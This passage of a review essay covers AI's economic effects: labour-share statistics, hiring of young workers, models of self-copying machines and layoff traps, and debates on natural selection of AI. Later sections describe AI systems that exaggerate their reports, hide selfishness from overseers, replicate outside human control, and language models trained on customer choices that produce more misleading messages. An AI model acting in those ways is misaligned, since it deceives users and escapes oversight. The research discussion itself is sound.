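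Sellers would also have to prove that a person did the work. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes a therapist, whose patients value her presence and professional responsibility, from a potter, whose customers value the attention that went into a bowl. The potter is more exposed to imitation because a machine can copy the bowl and a dishonest seller can lie about who made it. Without reliable certificates, buyers would have little reason to pay extra for human work.

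People may also think that humans ought to do certain jobs, whatever customers prefer. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that with enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything. But they also expect pressure to open these jobs to machines. If AI judges proved fairer than human ones, for example, defendants might demand them.

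Someone may also have to check what AI produces. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people keep some value as "verifiers of last resort", because a firm that relies on unchecked AI work may be liable for any damage it causes. But the paper also argues that people's remaining advantages are precarious, because AI may learn to do much of this work too.

Well-paid work of this kind would protect people's incomes more than it would protect their influence. Power station workers can bring a country to a halt by going on strike. If baristas, potters and athletes went on strike, life would be duller, but the automated economy would keep running. Judges and lawmakers would still have power, but there are few of them.

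### Workers and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would become less important to production, as horses did on farms before tractors replaced them entirely. Horses kept a comparative advantage, since there was always some work they were least bad at, but their work became worth less than their keep. If a tractor could do a horse's daily work for $4, and the horse's food and stable cost $10, the farmer had no reason to keep the horse.

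Human work could become worth too little to live on. Suppose $2 of compute could replace an hour of someone's work, and she needed $8 an hour to pay for food and rent. She could always find something useful to do and still not earn enough. Restrepo's proof rules this out for workers as a group if compute and labour are the only scarce resources, but not if land and energy are also scarce. It also doesn't rule this out for individual workers.

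Leontief had used the same comparison in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) to criticise the usual measure of productivity, output per worker. If a farm's harvest stays the same while the number of horses falls from 100 to 10, the harvest per horse rises tenfold, but nobody would conclude that horses had become more valuable. A rise in output per worker is likewise poor evidence that employers need workers more.

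Smith takes the comparison with horses seriously. He notes that their food became cheaper, but they lost the competition for city land and for the time of the people who looked after them. For people, he thinks the danger is that AI companies could bid up the price of energy until many could not afford fuel or even food. He gives the example of the Colorado River, where farm businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He suspects that chips will remain hard to make even when energy is plentiful, which would keep compute scarce and human work valuable, but he has never claimed that this is certain. In his 2026 repost he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

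Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own property, so those with enough shares or land could live comfortably even if nobody wanted their work. This would not help the many who own almost nothing.

Unlike horses, people can also vote. They can vote to tax compute, reserve farmland or pay everyone an income, and Smith thinks most governments would act before they let people starve. But people would have to win these measures mostly by voting, because strikes would no longer be effective.

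## What jobs, pay and output show so far

In Restrepo's model, the labour share falls towards zero as compute grows. The American labour share is far from zero, but it is at its lowest since the official series began in 1947. From the Second World War until early this century, it mostly stayed between 60 and 65 percent. In 2026 it was 53.7 percent in the first quarter (Quartz, 2026), 52.8 percent in the second (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026) and 52.7 percent in the third (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

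### Why the record low is weak evidence about AI

The labour share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than the value of what workers produce in an hour. In the third quarter, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.8 percent, while output per hour rose at 4.9 percent. Pay still grew by 1 percent after inflation. Workers can therefore become better off while their share shrinks, as they would in relative disempowerment.

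Over the past year the labour cost of a unit of output rose by 1.8 percent, so labour's share fell only because firms' prices rose faster. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, labour costs per unit would be more likely to fall. Those costs did fall at companies outside finance, by 0.8 percent, while profit per unit rose by 18.7 percent. That looks more like automation, but these companies include the makers of AI chips and servers, whose profits would rise in an investment boom even if their customers had not yet replaced any workers.

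Small changes in the series mean little because later revisions can be larger. The bureau first estimated the first-quarter share at 54.1 percent (Sethi, *Productivity*). It later lowered that estimate by 0.4 points, four times the fall between the second and third quarters.

The long decline in workers' share also began well before companies could buy useful AI. The share had already fallen from 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information, which lists globalisation, gig work and weaker unions among the possible causes. In *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, tighter control of costs and investment in equipment. JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, quoted in Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national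 income falls to a new low*, finds that returns on companies' capital rose around the pandemic and stayed at the higher level. ChatGPT brought generative AI to the public only in November 2022.

In *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026), the economist Joel Prakken looked for an effect of AI on the share of income that goes to workers. He expects AI agents to lower this labour share because they can replace some workers almost completely. When the price of older machines fell, firms bought proportionately more of them. If the price halved, firms bought about twice as many, so they spent the same amount and the labour share didn't change. If the price of an AI agent halves, firms might buy three times as many and spend 50% more, and a larger share of income would go to capital.

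Prakken found no such fall in the workers' share between the release of ChatGPT and the first quarter of 2026. His figures differ from the official ones because he leaves out taxes on production and imports, which go to neither workers nor owners. Suppose a company sells its output for $100 and pays $60 to workers and $40 to owners. If a new customs duty adds $5 and the company raises its price to $105, the workers' share of the sale drops from 60 to about 57 percent, even though workers and owners still receive the same amounts. Leaving out these taxes matters because American customs duties have surged recently.

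His data stop before the official share fell another point over the next two quarters. Taxes also don't fully explain that later fall, because profit margins reached a record in the second quarter. But record profits have many possible causes, and a national total cannot show how much of them came from replacing people with AI.

### Why other measures give other levels

News reports in December 2026 put workers' pay and benefits lower, at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) adds that corporate profits took a record share.

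This does not contradict the 52.7 percent, because the two figures divide different things:

| Measure | What counts as pay | What it is divided by | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Pay and benefits of everyone at work, with an estimate for the self-employed | Output of businesses outside farming | 52.7% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Gross domestic income | Pay and benefits of employees | All income produced in the country | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
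| Haver Analytics | Pay and benefits in private business outside farming | Output of those businesses, without taxes on production and imports | 61% (2022), with no fall by early 2026 |

The first measure counts self-employed people's pay, but the second does not. The second also counts as income the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which nobody earns by working. The levels of the two measures therefore can't be compared, and setting the 61 percent for 2022 beside the 49.6 percent for 2026 would wrongly suggest a collapse.

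### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records can give an earlier signal than the labour share because they show whom firms hire each month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of American firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, and compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022.

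The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the group most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If each set had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed set would now have 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 in the less exposed set. The widely quoted 19 percent is this gap, not a fall in the number of jobs. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

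Firms opened the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed jobs as in others. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, reduced hiring is the kind of change we should expect first, since a firm that can expand by adding AI agents has less need to recruit. But people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss is still small compared with the whole workforce.

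Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Their best evidence that it did comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, and did not fall in the same way where users mostly work with it on tasks. Higher interest rates or a slump in technology companies would not obviously produce that pattern, and the gap remained when the researchers left out technology companies and computer occupations.

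Differences in education weaken the case that AI has reduced young people's employment. Their employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI did about 18 percentage points worse than in the least exposed fifth, but allowing for how many graduates each occupation employs cuts the gap to 9 points. The data can't distinguish between two explanations for this. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at the formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case allowing for education hides part of AI's own effect.

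The pandemic also complicates the timing. Young people's jobs in work exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, then lost about 30 points relative to other jobs. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the boom. The other 17 took exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal explains less than half of the decline.

Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI was 13.2 points in ADP's records but 2.2 points in a national survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than most American firms. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) also reports that the discrepancy arises mostly in education, health care and public administration, and partly from recent revisions to the survey. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the change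 than for its size.

In France, too, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can do or assist with the tasks. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

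The French firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. Hiring can fall without reducing employment if fewer people leave, and in France contract terminations fell too. If a firm of 1,000 people usually loses and replaces 100 a year, and now loses and replaces 80, it still has 1,000 people but has offered 20 fewer openings. Young people suffer most from this because they are looking for a first job, and it can happen in any cautious labour market, even without AI. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that exposed jobs also tend to be jobs that people can do from home. A change in how firms treat remote work could therefore look like an effect of AI.

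In Canada the pattern is weaker still. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a general slowdown, though it does not rule out an additional effect in exposed jobs, which the American comparison is designed to isolate. An earlier Statistics Canada analysis, summarised in Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, found that employment grew at every level of exposure between November 2022 and December 2025, but less for people without a degree. Since exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, AI is unlikely to explain that difference.

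An Irish government report also found that AI had affected hiring more than existing jobs, according to Gizmodo. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still make modest use of it. All these studies compare occupations or firms that differ in many ways besides AI. Together they make it fairly likely that AI has kept some young people from getting a first job in office work, but they give no sign that it has pushed out large numbers of established workers.

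### Whether AI already does whole jobs

The effect may be limited partly because AI does parts of jobs much better than whole ones. Hong tested recent models on Epoch AI's own work. People at Epoch graded the results by hand, and none of the models met the group's standard. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 percent, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

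Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so an employer might drop the contractor but keep all its researchers. When a model scores 82 percent on a task, someone who understands the whole task still has to find the part that is wrong, so the score does not mean that the model can replace 82 percent of a researcher.

Programming allows a larger-scale comparison because it is the office work that AI does best. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

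Such a gap could arise because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what fails. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 13 hours and the release takes 77, so the team can produce 30 percent more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the increase would be only 56 percent. The 64 hours are an assumption, and developers may also have used AI to write code that nobody needed. In either case, the work still done by people limits what the firm can sell, and as in Korinek and Suh's model, that work becomes more valuable until machines can do it too.

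In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, but only 31 percent of the users had seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The firms expect larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. In a euro-area survey that the Banque de France (2026) analysed, however, manufacturers and service companies that used AI more intensively tended to expect their workforce to grow faster. These firms may have adopted AI because they were already growing, so the survey does not prove that AI creates jobs.

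National output figures do not yet show large-scale automation either. American output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947. But in the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent while hours worked did not change. A single quarter is weak evidence, especially since the bureau's first estimate of productivity growth had been 3.6 percent, but several years like it would be hard to explain without extensive automation.

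### What each side should expect to see

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the labour share should keep falling, even with taxes excluded, and should fall furthest in the industries that use AI most. The hiring gap should spread from beginners to experienced workers, and dismissals should follow. Output should grow while hours worked stay flat or decline. They give no date for these changes, so a few years without them would not refute the thesis.

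If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms will hire young people again to direct and check AI systems, and the labour share will depend mostly on other things, such as profits, taxes and unions. Roytburg says that in the 1990s a few companies took the early gains from computing, and then cheaper software spread through the economy and wages rose. A low labour share early in the AI boom is consistent with the same thing happening again.

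The speed of the fall would help to distinguish between these views. By Prakken's measure, the labour share fell by about a third of a percentage point a year between 2000 and 2022. The official share fell by 1.6 percent, or a little under one point, in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the share drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, which would require a fall of nearly 4 points a year. Two or three years at that pace, with taxes removed from the figures, would be strong evidence that machines were replacing people across much of the economy. A return to the pace of 2000 to 2022 would favour the critics.

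Following the gap as workers age would also be informative, because the people who were 23 when it opened will soon be 30. If AI has only removed the first step of a career, firms should run short of experienced staff and have to pay more for them. But if AI keeps improving as fast as experienced people do, the gap should appear among workers in their thirties, and their pay should not rise. In software, the sign to watch for is releases and downloads growing as fast as the amount of code, without any increase in staff.

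None of this evidence would show whether AI was marginalising everyone or concentrating power in a few people, because labour's share of income would fall in both cases. Distinguishing them would require knowing who receives the income from capital and whether those people still direct the companies that pay it.

The statistics on jobs and pay also measure influence only indirectly. Strikes would be a more direct test. If an insurer's remaining staff walked out for a month and customers still had their claims paid on time, the staff would have lost their bargaining power, whatever their salaries were.

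## Whether markets would weed out machines that serve themselves

Competition might drive out AI systems that serve themselves, as it tends to drive out dishonest shops. Two economic models describe how competition could instead lead to a result nobody wants. In one, machines make too many copies of themselves. In the other, machines do exactly what firms ask but replace the people who used to buy the firms' products.

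### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy that runs on hardware and electricity. Its output can become either new hardware or consumption goods, which stand for everything people want. The supply of electricity is fixed, and hardware lasts only one round of production, so the economy must keep replacing it. People own the firms and the electricity and receive all the income.

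Suppose that 100 machines share the available electricity and produce 200 units of output. Replacing the machines takes 100 units, and people consume the other 100. Extra machines would add to output, but by less and less, because each would have less electricity. If 400 machines produced 400 units, output would have doubled, but replacing the machines would take all of it and leave people nothing to consume.

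Software controls how each machine divides its output, and copies itself onto every new machine. Its setting, h, is the number of new machines that a machine makes before making consumption goods. When there are 100 machines, each produces 2 units. The best setting is h = 1, where a machine replaces itself and makes 1 unit of goods for people. A machine with h = 1.1 makes 1.1 new machines and only 0.9 units of goods. People control the electricity and can unplug any machine, but they can't edit its software.

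A small copying error might produce a variant with h = 1.1. It would spread because it makes more copies than the others do, even if it had no wish to survive. If it starts as 0.1 percent of all machines and prices do not respond, it makes up about 10 percent after 50 generations and 93 percent after 100.

Ely and Szentes have in mind both robots that build robots and AI that helps to train other AI. An example closer to today's economy might be a system that manages a data centre, if it orders slightly more chips than its owner needs and later versions learn from its records.

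### Prices work if buyers can read the software

Suppose an ordinary machine costs 1 and the electricity to run it costs another 1. A firm that uses one sells 1 unit of goods and 1 new machine for a total of 2, so it breaks even, as firms do under perfect competition. Now suppose buyers can read the software and will pay nothing for a machine with h = 1.1, which makes 1.1 new machines and 0.9 units of goods. A firm can get such a machine free, but the new machines it makes are worthless too. The firm earns 0.9 from goods, pays 1 for electricity and loses 0.1, so it does better to unplug the machine, and the variant dies out.

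Ely and Szentes prove that prices of this kind can protect the efficient economy from every variant. Transparency alone is not enough, however, because buyers must also act on what they know. If they paid 1 for every machine regardless of its software, the firm with the variant would take in 0.9 from goods and 1.1 from machines, again a total of 2, and would have no reason to unplug anything.

If buyers know nothing about the software, they can't pay different prices, and all machines get the same electricity. Any variant with h above 1 then outgrows the rest. The only stable outcome is the economy in which machines make only machines. It is stable because each machine has just enough electricity to make one copy, so no variant can make more.

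### Why careful measurement isn't enough

In practice, buyers could probably measure what a machine does even if they could not read its software. Ely and Szentes therefore let buyers see, with some error, how many new machines each machine has made. They prove that unless the measurement is perfect, the only stable outcome is still the one in which people consume nothing.

Their proof imagines a very strict market, which destroys all the offspring of any machine whose reading is too high to have come from an ordinary one. A variant then multiplies in each generation by:

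growth = h × chance of escaping detection

A variant spreads if this number is above 1. A variant that makes fewer extra machines grows more slowly, but its chance of being caught falls even faster, because a tiny excess shows up only if the measurement has almost the largest possible error in the same direction, which is very rare.

For example, suppose the error is never more than 0.1 in either direction, and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit:

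| Extra machines made | Chance of being caught | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |

The market eliminates the first two variants, but the third spreads. More accurate measurement would stop it too, though a variant with a smaller excess would still spread.

Better measurement slows a variant's spread. Even the fastest-growing variant needs nearly 1,000 generations to rise from 0.1 to 10 percent of all machines when measurement errors are up to 0.1, and about 94,000 when they are up to 0.01. If AI systems produced a new generation every day, that would take less than three years in the first case and more than 250 in the second. Ely and Szentes prove which outcomes are stable, but not how fast the economy would move from one to another.

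### What keeps people from stopping it

People in this model lose everything without giving up any legal rights. They still own the firms and the electricity, but the electricity becomes worthless because the machines that use it produce nothing for people. Competition and opaque software can therefore ruin owners even if they look after their affairs and never let AI own property. Critch's story of the production web relied on similarly unreadable software, but he did not work out whether prices could contain it.

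The result depends heavily on the rule that nobody can repair a machine. Real software companies can compare a copy with the original, restore an old version or send a correction to every customer, so accidental copying errors would be fairly easy to remove. A change that came from retraining would be harder to catch, because developers expect a retrained model to differ from the previous one.

The model also has no regulator to recall related machines, and buyers judge each machine by a single reading. If an inspector could identify 10,000 machines with the same software, the average of their readings would typically be wrong by about 0.0004, so a 1 percent excess, or 0.01, would be obvious. The inspector would need records of which machines came from which. The errors would also have to be independent, because averaging would not help if the measuring tool missed the same thing in every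 machine.

The distribution of errors matters too. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with a 1 percent excess would have a 5 percent chance of being caught, and under the same strict rule its line would shrink by about 4 percent a generation. Ely and Szentes's proof requires the largest errors to be vanishingly rare, which is plausible for many measurements but not all.

Finally, people in the model keep supplying all the electricity even when they get nothing in return. A real government would probably cut the power long before the shops were empty. Doing so would stop the machines, but people would have goods again only if somebody still had machines or software that could make them.

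*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) presents a more hopeful model, in which a customer uses AI from several companies that all have the wrong aims. Its example is a doctor who consults systems built by competing drug companies. Suppose one drug deserves a score of 7 and another a score of 6. The first company's system scores them 9 and 4, and the second company's scores them 5 and 8. The averages are 7 and 6, so the biases cancel out, but only because they point in different directions. If every company's system recommended buying a little more AI than the customer needed, the average recommendation would also be too high. The machines that spread in Ely and Szentes's economy all share a bias like this, because they all make too many machines.

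### Firms that lay off their own customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) assume that AI works as intended and examine what happens to sales when firms replace workers, who are also customers. Suppose ten firms sell similar products to the same public. A worker earns 100 and spends 40 of it on these products, and an AI system can do the same work for 70. A firm that replaces the worker saves 30. The 40 in lost sales is spread evenly over all ten firms, so this firm loses only 4 and gains 26 overall. Together, the ten firms save 30 but lose 40, so they are 10 worse off.

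If all ten firms replace one worker, each saves 30 but loses 4 in sales for every dismissal, so each ends up 10 worse off. But a firm that alone kept its worker would do even worse, losing 36 in sales and saving nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Davidson described between rival leaders, but it is harder to escape with so many firms. A firm that breaks an agreement not to automate gains 26, and its rivals can't easily check how much of its work it has automated.

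More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist that automated would lose the full 40, so it would keep the worker. With two firms, each would lose only 20 by automating, for a net gain of 10, so both would automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect excessive automation to be greatest in industries with many small competitors, not in those dominated by a few large companies.

They also argue that more productive AI would widen the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them as a group. If AI produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating, but when all firms automate equally, none gains any. Because lower prices would let each dollar buy more, they do not claim that people would be worse off overall.

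### A tax on automation or a basic income

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose, which is 36 in the example. Replacing the worker would then cost the firm 36 in tax and 4 in its own lost sales, more than the 30 it saves, so it keeps the worker. If AI cost only 50, the firm would save 50 and automate despite the tax. The firms as a group would also gain, because they would save 50 and lose 40 in sales. The tax therefore prevents only automation that costs the firms as a group more than it saves them.

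A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, does not change a firm's decision to automate. It raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates, so automating still brings a gain of 26. A tax on profits does not change the decision either. If the government takes half of every firm's profit, automating still brings a gain of 13.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say a basic income would still raise living standards, and they limit their result to payments that do not depend on losing a job. Payments to people who lose their jobs would reduce the problem directly. If insurance replaced three-quarters of a dismissed worker's pay, the lost sales would fall from 40 to 10, and the firms as a group would gain 20 by automating. Retraining that led to new jobs would have a similar effect, and the tax could pay for it.

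The tax would be hard to collect, because the tax office would have to know how much work each firm had automated. Firms might also move the work abroad. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, study a different harm from automation, which is that young workers lose the simple tasks they would have learned from. They warn that a general tax on the technology could backfire, because it would also discourage experienced managers from using it to create new kinds of work. They would instead tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise the creation of new ones.

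### Where the lost wages go

When the firm replaces the worker, the AI supplier gets 70 of the 100 she earned and the firm's owners keep 30. The basic model leaves out any spending of this money on the ten firms' products. If the supplier's staff and shareholders and the firm's owners spent 40 percent of it there, as the worker did, sales would not fall. The trap therefore depends on the money going to people who spend less of it, or spend it elsewhere.

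Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider owners who spend part of their profits on the firms' products. They find that this spending reduces the problem but can't solve it when lost sales exceed the saving. Even if the owners in the example spent the entire saving of 30, they could not replace the 40 in lost sales. But their analysis leaves out the 70 that goes to the AI supplier. Counting it might change the result a good deal, although wealthy shareholders tend to save more of their income than workers do.

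In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks what would happen if the money went unspent. He imagines an island where 10 owners have all the fish and coconuts they want, and 100 workers have lost their jobs to machines. The machines could produce 10,000 units, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

In Imas's numerical example, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 5 percent. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. The example assumes that nobody invests the owners' savings, so output falls by nearly half even though AI has made everything cheaper. If owners did invest their savings, output could stay the same, but investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent. Imas doubts that the economy would shrink. He expects people to find new things to want and governments to step in,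 though he thinks weak demand could slow growth. An economy that put half its output into new machines might avoid a slump, but it would be moving towards the economy that Ely and Szentes describe.

Central banks could also respond by cutting interest rates. In the model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), automation leads to a slump if policy doesn't change. If the central bank cuts rates enough to keep everyone employed, automation leads to a boom instead, and workers eventually consume more because output grows by more than their share of it shrinks. Inflation may rise at first, and the bank may later be unable to cut rates further, so Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment as well. Their remedy needs some work that machines cannot do, because workers' share of income in the model would fall to zero if machines could do every task.

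The trap also disappears if dismissed workers soon find jobs that pay as well as their old ones. If the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little, because each firm would get only part of the extra sales that came from workers' higher pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting losses of income. This is good evidence about those workers, but total spending also depends on whether other people earn more.

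If the AI system in the example cost 20 instead of 70, the firms would save 80 for each worker they replaced and lose 40 in sales. Owners as a group would gain by replacing everyone, and only the workers would be worse off. No automation at all would therefore be best for owners only while AI is not much cheaper than people. Even when AI is much cheaper, firms may automate too fast. In an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, AI costs 30 percent of a wage, each task is harder to automate than the last, and firms in a crowded market automate twice as much as would be best for them together.

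Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model predicts that profits should fall in industries with mass layoffs, whereas cheaper production would normally raise them. American profits were at record levels in 2026 and total employment was still growing, so the national figures show no sign of the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that job losses have not yet been large or fast enough to test the idea. They suggest looking at customer support, where thousands of firms are replacing staff at the same time.

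### Natural selection or breeding

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues more broadly that competition would favour many kinds of selfish AI. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the only three conditions that natural selection needs: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI meets these conditions if companies offer different systems, build new ones from old ones and imitate whatever sells. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome, Internet Explorer's rival.

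Selection served the users in that case, but Hendrycks points out that a system can also spread by only appearing useful. Suppose two bookkeeping systems save their clients the same amount of money, but one exaggerates the savings in its monthly reports. More clients renew their contracts for that one, and other companies copy its way of reporting, so dishonest bookkeeping spreads even if nobody intended it. Hendrycks expects deceptive and power-seeking systems to spread faster than others. He stresses that they don't need selfish intent, just as a parasite doesn't need it to harm its host.

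The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that whether selection produces selfishness depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeders kept aggressive animals from reproducing, and many breeds became gentle and obedient. Breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test AI is domesticated too. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release after GPT-4, so GPT-5 did not arise from competition in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred vicious dogs on purpose and an army might do the same with AI.

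Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition can work like selective breeding when customers and regulators want safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to understand than an aeroplane, but breeders improved crops and animals for centuries without knowing what genes were. Breeders sometimes failed, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

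People can select only against what they notice, however, and selfishness in AI may be harder to notice than a plane crash or a dog bite. Boudry and Friederich recognise that natural selection could make domesticated AI selfish if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and its designers failed to notice and correct it, but they know of no compelling reason to expect that. There is one in Ely and Szentes's model, where variants survive by deviating too little for buyers to detect. But these variants succeed only because nobody in the model can correct the software or recall machines that share it. Human breeders of AI could do both, so the model is a much better argument against relying on prices alone than against relying on breeders.

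An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would have to be selfish already, so natural selection would not explain how it became selfish. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks's theory, but a system that had become selfish in some other way could still hide it from customers.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI could gravely endanger human societies if it went "feral", meaning that it copied itself and competed for computing power and money without human supervision. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says that a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" by the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels challenges the comparison with domestication. Their main recommendation, according to a statement from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, is that human control over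 the reproduction of AI should be "absolute and complete". Both sides therefore want people to decide which systems get copied, and disagree mainly about how easily people could lose that control.

Even feral AI might have some reason to serve people if it depended on them for resources. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), some AI systems use all their resources to copy themselves, while others use some to help people. Helping uses up resources, but it keeps people able to support AI, so natural selection can favour a mixture of the two. But if people's support does not reach the helpful systems accurately enough, selection favours no helpfulness at all. Researchers have begun to study such selection with real language models, as in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), which replaces bankrupt AI agents with altered copies of the most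 profitable ones.

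## What AI does when told to maximise profit

The dishonest bookkeeping system in Hendrycks's theory spreads because clients can't tell that it exaggerates. Researchers have looked for the same effect in real language models by training them on what customers choose. Others have given AI agents a shop and some money and watched how they behave.

### Training models on what sells

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to write sales pitches. A model wrote two pitches for the same Amazon product, and 20 customers simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning pitch. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the experiment with campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed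 the models to stay truthful.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, checked for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results of the second method. A model that had not improved with training would win 50 percent of the time.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
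|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. The clearest increase was Qwen's on social media, where the paper reports a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, or about three more false posts in every hundred. The evidence on sales is much weaker. Llama produced about three more misleading pitches per thousand after training, but when GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, its counts for the same pitches differed by about eight per thousand.

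The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but election disinformation did not increase on average.

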